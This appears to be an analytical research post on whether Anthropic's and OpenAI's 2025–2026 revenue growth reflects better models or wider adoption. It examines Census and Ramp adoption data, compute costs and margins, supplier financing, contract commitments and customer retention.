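The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The share that said they used it in any business function rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, an increase of about a fifth in eight months. By comparison, the two companies' combined revenue run rate rose 3.5x between the end of December and the summer.

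Both figures can be right because the survey counts firms and the run rate counts dollars. A firm that buys one subscription affects the Census percentage as much as a firm that spends $100 million. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees. Even if all of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers were American, they would be 0.2% of those firms, yet they provide 74% of its revenue. These customers could triple their spending without changing the Census percentage, since they already count as users.

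The comparison is rough, because AI companies also sell to consumers and foreign firms. Reuters reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025. Survey respondents may also not know that their colleagues use a chatbot or that their firm's software includes an AI model. But these problems are much too small to explain the gap between a rise of a fifth and one of 3.5x. Most of the growth must have come from heavier spending by businesses and people who were already using AI.

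Signing up the 78% of American firms that don't use AI would add little revenue unless they gave it substantial work. Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers pay an average of about $230 a year, close to the price of a basic subscription. If all 4.7 million remaining firms paid that much, they would add about $1 billion a year, just over 1% of Anthropic's October run rate. If they paid $10,000 each, they would add $47 billion.

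The Census figures partly support the slow-diffusion view, because they show how little of the economy has started using AI three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. But they also suggest that revenue doesn't depend on broad adoption. If a few thousand companies can multiply their spending in a year, AI revenue could reach several hundred billion dollars while most firms still hardly use it.

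### Whether revenue follows capability

The AI Futures Project's revenue method assumes that revenue rises tenfold for about every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A good fit between the two is weak evidence that one causes the other, because both have risen steadily for years. Almost anything that grew over the same period, such as spending on data centres, would fit revenue about as well.

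A better test is whether revenue growth stays steady when ECI growth does. The next table shows how many ECI points accompanied a tenfold rise in revenue. Each figure is Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual revenue multiple.

| Revenue | Annual multiple | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 9x | 15 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3.9x | 24 |
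| Both companies, 2025 | 4.7x | 21 |
| Both companies, end of 2025 to summer 2026 | 7.5x | 16 |
| Both companies, end of July to end of October 2026 | 2.4x | 37 |

The last column varies by more than a factor of two, but it would be about the same in every row if ECI alone determined revenue. The 37 is the least reliable number, since it covers only three months, and a new model may take longer than that to affect spending. But the difference between the companies lasted all of 2025, when both were selling some of the best models in the world.

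Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times its revenue a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute spending therefore rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level. Better models may explain part of that increase, because customers will pay more for them. Anthropic could also have given customers a larger share of its chips and run its models more efficiently. In the third quarter, this ratio fell by 17%, mainly because Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity.

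Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Had customers bought the same amount at the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. But the lower prices probably led customers to buy more, so the true effect on revenue was smaller.

Comparing Anthropic's sales through cloud companies with its direct sales gives cleaner evidence, because both channels sell largely the same Claude models. Anthropic's total revenue grew 11.9x in 2025, and the cloud share rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, so cloud sales grew about 17x and direct sales about 9x. Better models can't easily explain that difference. If cloud sales had grown only as fast as direct sales, total revenue would have grown 9.3x. Wider distribution probably added less than the gap between 9.3x and 11.9x, because some cloud customers would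 otherwise have bought directly.

The same comparison suggests the opposite for early 2026. Cloud sales were 48% of revenue in the first half, almost unchanged, so both channels grew at about the same pace. We would expect such an even surge if customers everywhere were responding to better coding agents, though a fashion for using more tokens could have had the same effect.

### Evidence that could separate the two

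Comparing revenue just before and after a model's release should show how much customers care about better models. Anthropic's run rate suits this comparison because most of it reflects a short period. The company multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

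Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Only nine days of the usage behind its September run rate came after the release, while all of the usage behind October's did. The run rate rose 14% in October, compared with 9% in August and September together. Before Anthropic published the October figure, thezvi predicted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Opus 5.5 would speed up growth again. He thought growth had slowed in the third quarter because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

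The timing supports the idea that better models raise revenue, but October is only one month. thezvi mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and according to the filing, holidays can affect the run rate, so some of the rebound may have come from people returning to work. A proper test would compare revenue growth after many model releases with growth in ordinary months.

A model release can also move revenue from one AI company to another without enlarging the market. Sacra says businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. Some of Anthropic's October gain may therefore have come at OpenAI's expense. If OpenAI's run rate was flat that month, the two companies' combined run rate rose by only about 8%.

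OpenAI's recent growth fits less well with a close link between capability and revenue. It began releasing Astra in early September, but its revenue run rate then stopped rising. Daily use of Codex, its coding agent, increased tenfold between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times, while the company's run rate rose by less than 25%. Usage can grow far faster than revenue, at least for a while, because many Codex users have subscriptions, and their extra use brings in no extra money until they reach their plan's limits.

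Sales of an unchanged model would measure adoption more directly. If Anthropic kept selling a model at the same price for a year and sales of that model tripled, better models couldn't be the cause. But customers usually switch when a replacement comes out, so an old model's sales may fall even while AI use is spreading. The most informative customers would be those who stay on one version, for example because they have tested it thoroughly and don't want to repeat the work. Growth in their spending would come almost entirely from adoption.

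Anthropic may already have useful data from the opposite case, in which customers suddenly lost access to its best models. In the summer of 2026 the company was ordered to block foreign nationals from those models, and it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, says that teams with a backup plan barely noticed the shutdown, while everyone else had to scramble.

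Weekly revenue from that period would show how much of customers' spending depends on having the most capable models. If customers moved to Anthropic's weaker models and spent about as much as before, wider adoption would explain more of the company's revenue than its sales around new releases suggest. A sharp fall in revenue would support the view that growth comes from better models, although some customers might have switched to OpenAI. Quarterly accounts are too coarse to show either effect.

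## How subsidised prices and supplier financing affect the signal

Revenue is good evidence of AI's usefulness only if customers would keep buying at a price that covered the cost of providing it. Suppose an hour of an AI agent's work costs $10 to provide and the company sells it for $5. People who value that hour at $7 will buy it, but they would stop if the price rose to $10. Their payments count as revenue even though the work is worth less to them than it costs to provide. With enough money from investors, a company could increase its revenue this way for years.

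### Serving customers, free users and the next model

AI companies spend money on running models for paying customers, running them for free users, and training new models. If customers pay less than it costs to run the model for them, the company loses money on each sale, and growth makes the loss bigger. Spending on free users is closer to advertising. Training a model costs the same however many customers use it, so growth spreads that cost over more sales.

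The next table shows what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure for every $100 of revenue. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which took the totals and the cost of serving customers from the prospectus and estimated the other two rows.

| Cost per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $88 | $15 |
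| Free access (at most) | $10 | $4 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $103 | $36 |
| Total | $201 | $55 |

Anthropic once sold below the cost of serving its customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, was reportedly minus 94% in 2024, so it spent almost $2 on serving customers for each dollar they paid. In November 2025, DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* reported that the company expected the margin to reach 77% in 2028. The margin was already about 85% in the first half of 2026.

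That 85% may look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic uses one pool of chips for all its work and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between research and serving customers. Assigning too much to research would make serving customers look cheaper than it is. Operating profit is a safer measure because it subtracts all of these costs, however the company divides them.

Training is also closer to a recurring cost than a one-off investment, because AI companies have to keep paying for new models as old ones go out of date. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic’s S-1: Finance Takeaways* (2026), from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would lower the first-half margin to 55.5%. By the same arithmetic, counting all of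 it would leave about 26%, before partner fees, marketing and administration.

### Subscriptions and metered sales

A company can earn a healthy margin overall and still lose money on some customers. In an illustrative example, a million tokens cost the company $2 to serve, subscribers pay $100 a month, and metered customers pay $5 per million tokens.

| Customer | Tokens a month | Cost to serve | Profit on a subscription | Profit if metered |
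|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 10 million | $20 | $80 | $30 |
| Heavy user | 200 million | $400 | –$300 | $600 |

If one subscriber in ten is a heavy user, the company makes $420 a month on every ten subscribers. If three in ten are heavy users, it loses $340. Coding agents make heavy use more likely, because one person can leave several running all day.

The heavy user adds only $100 to revenue while consuming tokens that would cost $1,000 at the metered price. Suppose the company moves this user to metered billing and the user then consumes 80% fewer tokens. Revenue from this user doubles to $200 despite the drop in usage.

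Subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, which limits how much of that revenue could depend on loss-making plans. Subscriptions matter more at OpenAI, which expected half of its 2028 revenue to come directly from ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's accounts and OpenAI's losses

The next table shows Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue, and its operating result. The first-quarter figures are the difference between the half-year and second-quarter figures.

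| Period | Revenue | Compute costs as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | 201% | –$2.14 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | 160% | –$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 72% | –$1.67 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 48% | $0.97 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 55% | –$0.69 billion |
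| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 58% | –$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's second quarter was its only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing its third-quarter loss to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. But the short-term compute is a real cost of serving customers and training models, and Anthropic expects to use more of it in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

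Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor lends $1 billion and can convert the loan into 10 million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, the note is worth $3 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record a $2 billion loss even though it hasn't paid out any more money. Existing shareholders bear a cost, since they will own a smaller share of a more valuable company, but the recorded loss is not evidence about whether Claude sells for more than it costs.

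Anthropic's cash figures support a similar conclusion. Thezvi notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion at the end of June. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and the available figures for its losses are older. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its profit for July to September 2025 by $3.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. If that share matched Microsoft's 27% stake, which it may not have, OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in those three months. In November 2025 DonanımHaber reported that OpenAI's cash outflow was expected to be $14 billion in 2026 and to total $115 billion by 2029. OpenAI's revenue has since exceeded its plan, but its spending may have too.

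### What the critics got right

The writer and podcaster Ed Zitron, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, attacked reports in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to make its first operating profit, $559 million on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. He mainly objected that SpaceX had discounted Anthropic's compute in the same months that Anthropic was presenting as profitable. The blog post *Anthropic is profitable for a specific quarter* quotes his conclusion that the profit came from accountancy rather than a better business model.

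The discount could have accounted for a large share of Anthropic's operating profit. The SpaceX contract was worth $1.25 billion a month and up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to InterCapital. That total equals 36 monthly payments, so the contract probably covered no more than two months of the second quarter, which would have cost $2.5 billion at full price. A 39% discount on that would equal the whole $974 million operating profit that Anthropic later reported. It's unclear how large the discount was, or whether SpaceX charged less because it hadn't yet delivered all the chips.

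The third quarter is a better test, because Anthropic was paying for $5.0 billion of short-term compute and presumably had a smaller introductory discount. It made a small operating loss, but would have made a profit without the donation charge. Zitron was right that one profitable quarter proved little, but the later results don't support the idea that Anthropic was selling far below cost.

Zitron also said in *Anthropic Is Not Profitable Unless You Remove Its Costs* (2026), a podcast episode, that Anthropic's revenue claims didn't match its finance chief's sworn affidavit. An article linked from the episode contrasts $5 billion stated in court with $19 billion stated publicly. Both figures could be correct if the first was all revenue to date and the second was a run rate. The audited revenue in Anthropic's filing adds up to $5.02 billion for 2023 to 2025, and $19 billion would be a plausible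 run rate for March 2026.

His earlier criticism holds up better. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports, citing people with direct knowledge of the bills, that Anthropic spent well over 100% of its revenue on Amazon's cloud. The filing can't confirm the Amazon figure, but it shows total compute costs of 160% of revenue in 2025. Anyone who concluded then that investors were paying for much of Anthropic's growth was right. Costs have since grown far more slowly than revenue, which undermines his claim in *Why Are We Still Doing This?* that AI companies have no path to profitability.

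Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, predicted that Anthropic would leak claims of profit to the press but never put them in writing. Less than a month later, Anthropic reported the second-quarter profit in its public filing.

### When suppliers are also investors

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and each has promised more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude to their cloud customers. Critics call such deals circular because an investor can give Anthropic money and get it back as payment for chips.

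Suppose Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud. Google records $10 billion of sales. Anthropic records an investment and then an expense, but no revenue. This arrangement can make demand for Google's cloud look stronger than it is. If a law firm then buys Claude through Google, Anthropic records revenue, but that money comes from the law firm.

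An investor's money becomes Anthropic's revenue only when the investor buys Claude for its own use. Some investors do, since the filing describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". But even if Anthropic's five largest customers were all investors that bought Claude only because they had invested, the rest of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would still be almost ten times its total revenue in the same months of 2025. Excluding purchases by smaller customers that are also investors would lower that multiple a little.

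Suppliers affect AI companies' sales mainly by helping to cover their costs. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) also names the memory-chip maker Micron among the investors. Nearly a quarter of the new money came from companies that sell chips or computing capacity.

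Suppliers also help with credit. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom promises to cover lenders' losses. Hindustan Times describes one such deal for $35 billion and another for $63 billion. Anthropic isn't the borrower, so its reported debt of $6.2 billion leaves out most of the borrowing that supports its growth. If Broadcom's promise lowers the interest rate, Anthropic probably pays less to rent the chips than it would otherwise.

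These suppliers have reasons to keep funding Anthropic besides customers' current demand for Claude. They earn money when Anthropic buys compute, and they can report a profit when its valuation rises. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in one quarter of 2025. The suppliers' financing is therefore weak evidence that AI is useful, though customers' payments are good evidence of it.

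### Almost $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it compute and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion within twelve months of the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. It expects a further $150–175 billion under agreements that don't fix an amount.

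Some of this spending is avoidable. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of it depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or comes from contracts with termination rights. Other contracts are stricter. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus covered $518 billion of spending with six partners, about 80% of which Anthropic either couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of use.

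The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. If compute kept costing 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $180 billion of annual revenue to support them. That is a little less than its reported forecast for 2028. The contracts show that Anthropic expects to grow, but it wouldn't need to grow anything like 10x a year to meet them.

The News International's *Anthropic investors may be missing $150bn warning ahead of IPO* reports a more worrying estimate from podcast host Ed Elson, who thinks compute could cost about $150 billion next year. That is more than twice the committed payments for the next twelve months, so it would require much more short-term compute.

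The Financial Times tried to calculate how much revenue would justify the commitments. Mint gives the steps. The newspaper started with $901 billion, slightly more than the filing's total, added the payments without a fixed amount, and rounded the result to $1 trillion. It treated all of this as capital invested in the business and asked for a 20% annual return, based on the records of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It then assumed a 17% tax rate and an operating margin of 40%:

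$1 trillion × 0.20 / (0.83 × 0.40) = $602 billion a year

This would exceed the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is about $471 billion. But the calculation treats 15 years of future payments as if Anthropic had already invested them. Much of the money is rent, which companies normally deduct from each year's revenue before calculating their margin. The calculation therefore counts rent both as an expense and as an investment that must earn a return. Applying the same formula only to the payments due by the end of 2030 gives $270 billion. The Financial Times itself described the calculation as a rough approximation, not a forecast.

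Even the full $602 billion doesn't require an economic transformation. Anthropic's run rate would reach it by the end of 2030 if it grew 1.6x a year from October's $81 billion. That growth rate is within the range the slow-diffusion view allows.

Anthropic is at risk if its growth arrives late. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that a company that buys compute for growth of 10x a year could go bankrupt if it grows only 5x, or if its timing is off by a year. Short-term contracts reduce this risk but could leave Anthropic short of compute. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that two SpaceX agreements will provide about $3.1 billion of compute a month once fully delivered, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice starting in early 2027. If SpaceX ended them before other data centres were ready, Anthropic's revenue could fall while demand was still rising.

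### How much growth would survive full-cost prices

Anthropic's revenue covered 33% of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2025 and 96% a year later. Revenue grew 13x between the two periods, so Anthropic grew fastest while its subsidy was shrinking. If a company were growing by repeatedly cutting its prices, its revenue would cover a falling share of its costs.

To cover the remaining 4%, Anthropic would need to raise its prices by about 4% if it kept all its customers. The effect on revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If elasticity is a constant e, multiplying prices by k multiplies revenue by k^(1 − e). When e is 1, the higher price exactly offsets the lost purchases, so revenue stays the same.

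The next table uses illustrative elasticities. The last two rows also assume that suppliers have been charging Anthropic much less for compute than it is worth.

| Costs that prices must cover | Price rise | Revenue lost if e = 1 | If e = 2 | If e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported costs, January–September 2026 | 4% | none | 4% | 7% |
| Compute costs 50% higher | 32% | none | 24% | 43% |
| Compute costs twice as high | 60% | none | 38% | 61% |

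Even a 61% loss would leave Anthropic with about five times its revenue of a year earlier. But the table assumes that all costs fall with sales, and training costs wouldn't. The remaining customers would therefore have to pay more, and if demand was very sensitive to price, Anthropic might have to cut research instead.

The little evidence on how buyers respond to price comes mostly from price cuts. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. The company's run rate still rose by 14% in October. If all its customers had switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, that rise would mean they bought 90% more work, which implies an elasticity of about 1.3. This estimate is rough because many customers used other models and Opus 5.5 was also better at the work.

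Evidence about price rises is weaker. In *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, Zitron described 2025 pricing that raised costs for coding start-ups. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, he suggested that developers were becoming dissatisfied with Cursor, which depended on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose by about 80% in the last months of 2025. But many companies limited their engineers' AI spending in 2026, which suggests that large bills can change behaviour.

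Anthropic also says it has consistently had more demand than compute. If so, it could probably raise prices somewhat and sell any capacity this freed to customers it currently can't serve. If Anthropic alone raised prices a lot, many buyers would switch to OpenAI or Google, taking their spending with them. The industry's total revenue would fall by less if every company charged the full cost, because customers would have fewer cheap alternatives.

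On its reported costs, Anthropic would probably lose less than a tenth of its revenue if it charged enough to break even. OpenAI could lose much more. If it spends $14 billion more cash than it takes in this year, as was expected in 2025, and earns $35 billion of revenue, it would need to raise prices by about 40% to close the gap. With an elasticity of 2, that would cut its revenue by 29% and reduce its growth in 2026 from 2.7x to 1.9x. With an elasticity of 3, growth would fall to 1.4x.

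## Whether customers stay and what they get for their money

Even a customer who pays the full cost of running an AI model may drop it a year later because it did too little. Churn is the loss of customers, or of their spending, over a period. Net revenue retention combines those losses with any extra spending by the customers who stay:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid then

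The measure counts customers who left as zero and excludes customers who joined during the year. Anthropic reported about 900% for September 2026. In June, PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, had conservatively estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

### What 900% retention can hide

If 100 customers each paid $1 million last year, and they all stay and spend nine times as much this year, retention is 900%. If 40 leave and the other 60 spend 15 times as much, those 60 pay $900 million and retention is still 900%.

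An AI company could plausibly lose 40% of its customers in a year. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its business customers pay. In early 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* put churn at around 4% of businesses a month for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If every customer were equally likely to cancel each month, 39% (1 − 0.96¹²) would leave within a year. The real loss is probably smaller, because new customers tend to cancel soonest and some who cancel come back. Ramp's rate also gives a five-person firm with two subscriptions the same weight as a bank.

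The customer figures that Sacra and The Indian Express take from Anthropic's filing don't show how many customers left. Retention is also an average, and a few very large accounts can dominate it, which is why OnlyCFO recommends medians instead. If one of the 100 customers raised its spending from $1 million to $801 million and the other 99 spent the same as before, retention would again be 900%.

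The figure can also stay high long after growth stops. For example, a customer might spend $1 million a month through March 2026 and $10 million a month after that. If the company compares twelve-month totals, retention is 550% in September 2026 and keeps rising to 1,000% in March 2027, after a year of flat spending. If Anthropic calculates retention this way, the surge of early 2026 could keep its figure high well into 2027.

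### Large customers with few obligations

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, but the company has become less dependent on any single customer. Two customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, according to ITPro, and none supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

Revenue may have become more concentrated on a broader measure. The data firm YipitData estimated that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers generated 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). That article is a repost, so the figure needs some caution. The top 1% also includes more companies than it did, because Anthropic now has far more customers.

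Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Sacra reports that at the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet booked, equal to about ten weeks of sales at that month's run rate. Accounting rules let companies leave some short contracts out of this figure, so customers may have committed to more. But Anthropic had committed to pay its suppliers $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, about five times the reported contracted revenue.

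Businesses seem to have little need to commit themselves. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that customers have more bargaining power in contract negotiations and rarely agree to unusually high spending. He bases this on what he has heard from businesses that signed or saw such deals.

Anthropic might also turn away some revenue. It estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Cutting them off would look like churn, but wouldn't mean they had found Claude useless.

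### Revenue that depends on customers' customers

Some of the biggest buyers of AI models resell what they buy. Cursor, for example, pays model developers for tokens and charges programmers for a finished coding tool. If it collects $100 from a programmer and pays Anthropic $60 of it, Anthropic loses that $60 when the programmer cancels. Anthropic also loses it if Cursor switches to another model, even if the programmer never notices. Adding the two companies' revenue would give $160, though the programmer spent only $100.

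Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate in 2025, according to a VentureBeat report that Freedom Bunker repeats. That is 24%, the same as the combined share of the two largest customers in Anthropic's 2025 accounts. Those customers may well be the same two companies, but Anthropic hasn't named them. Cursor has since built Composer 2.5, an alternative to Claude, from a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

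A supplier can end the relationship too. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's users could choose another company's model inside Cursor, or move to Codex and pay OpenAI directly. OpenAI would lose a customer, but total spending on AI might hardly change.

Resale probably explains some of the highest spending in Ramp's data. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI. Firms in the top 10% spent $801 and the median firm spent $16.32. If an employee costs $15,000 a month, spending $10,200 on AI tools for that person would have to raise their productivity by 68% to break even. A start-up with 20 staff and thousands of users could easily spend that much per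 employee, because most of the tokens would serve its users.

Kharazian says that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. A start-up with investors' money can sell its product for less than it pays for the tokens. Anthropic could therefore charge enough to cover its costs and still depend on a subsidy from the start-up's investors. Coatue, an investment firm, co-led funding rounds for both Anthropic and Cursor's parent company. If venture funding stopped, Anthropic would probably lose some revenue even if programmers liked the tools as much as ever.

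### Changing suppliers or giving up AI

Industry totals are better evidence of AI's usefulness than one company's sales, because customers who switch providers still think AI is worth paying for. Suppose 100 businesses each pay OpenAI $100 a month, then ten move to Anthropic at the same price and five stop buying AI. OpenAI loses 15% of its revenue, but the industry loses only 5%. Only the five businesses that stopped buying weaken the case that AI is useful.

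Early in 2026, most businesses that started paying Anthropic kept paying OpenAI too. Ramp found that 79% of Anthropic's customers paid both companies, and that too few businesses cancelled OpenAI to indicate a mass departure. By October, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid any AI company. At least 28.6% of businesses (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) must therefore have paid both, compared with 16% in January. The comparison is loose because Ramp's customer base changes.

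A business that pays both companies can move nearly all its work from one to the other without cancelling anything. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* cites Ramp data showing that more businesses than ever regularly switch between providers, helped by software that sends each task to a suitable model. Some may have switched away from Anthropic in September. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), another repost, on Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic's token sales to businesses on Ramp fell 13% while total token spending was nearly flat. If those figures are right, rivals gained most of what Anthropic lost, which would fit thezvi's view that Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's.

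Statistics on individual models can make customers look even less loyal. In *The AI Colander*, the investor Tunguz finds that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers for five months, while software companies keep roughly 90%. But a customer who moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would count as a loss for the older model, even though Anthropic keeps the revenue.

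Fewer businesses appear to be giving up AI altogether than starting to use it. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid for AI rose by 0.4 percentage points in August, 0.6 in September and 1.0 in October. Ramp counts only businesses that made a payment that month, so these gains are net of businesses that stopped paying. Ramp's customers aren't typical, however. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, presents the series as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but the Census Bureau's much broader survey found 22% using it.

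A Canadian dataset follows the same businesses over time, so it is closer to a retention rate for AI as a whole. The expense-management company Float tracked 2,644 firms that were active on its platform in both August 2024 and August 2026. Their monthly AI spending grew roughly twelvefold, or about 3.5x a year, according to BetaKit's *How Canadian finance teams are turning unpredictable AI spend*. The share of firms paying for AI rose from 27% to 47%, so spending per paying firm must have risen about sevenfold. These totals include firms that gave up AI but exclude firms that left Float or went out of business.

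Some businesses may stay because leaving has become difficult. ITPro reports that 47% of enterprises would be unable to function properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow, based on Zapier's poll of 500 US executives. That seems inconsistent with median spending of $16 per employee per month, and Zapier may have an interest in the result because it sells automation software.

### More use without more spending

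Businesses on Ramp kept using more AI in the autumn of 2026, but their spending on it barely grew. Token spending rose 42% in July and then only 1.5% across August and September combined, according to Freedom Bunker. Kharazian found that AI spending rose 1.65% in October, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% over the latest month. If both figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens rose about 29% (1.0165 / 0.79 − 1).

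Kharazian blames the slowdown mainly on falling prices. Falling prices are a problem for AI companies, but they don't suggest that customers are losing interest. He also thinks adoption may be near "the top of the S-curve", in which case further growth would have to come from heavier use. Ramp sells tools for controlling AI bills, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to those bills.

Ramp's figures are a poor guide to Anthropic's total revenue. Businesses in Ramp's sample spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, yet Anthropic's run rate rose 14%. The sample is mostly American, and a business that buys Claude through Amazon or Google may appear in the data as a customer of the cloud company. The two figures also cover slightly different dates.

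Ramp's data seem more reliable for the typical firm. The median of $16.32 a month comes to $196 a year, and in a separate survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of the firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Ramp's median rose by 93 cents, or 6%, in October. At that rate it would double in a year. Even then, a typical firm would spend less than 5% of what firms in the top tenth of Ramp's sample spend now.

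Some heavy users have hit their budgets. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, which covered data for April, reports that Uber's technology chief said the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes businesses that made a cheaper model the default for all staff. Ramp itself restricts use of the most capable models for certain recurring overnight tasks.

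Customers also don't always pay for the best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that a month after Anthropic released Fable 5, its most expensive model, Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on them. Kharazian concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. But thezvi notes that Fable also had problems with data retention, which could have deterred some companies regardless of price. By October, the most capable models from both companies accounted for 69.5% of spending, slightly more than the month before.

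Spending data can't show how many AI projects fail. If a company abandons an AI customer-service project and spends the same budget on AI for its programmers, its AI bill stays the same.

### Whether the spending pays off

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion of revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

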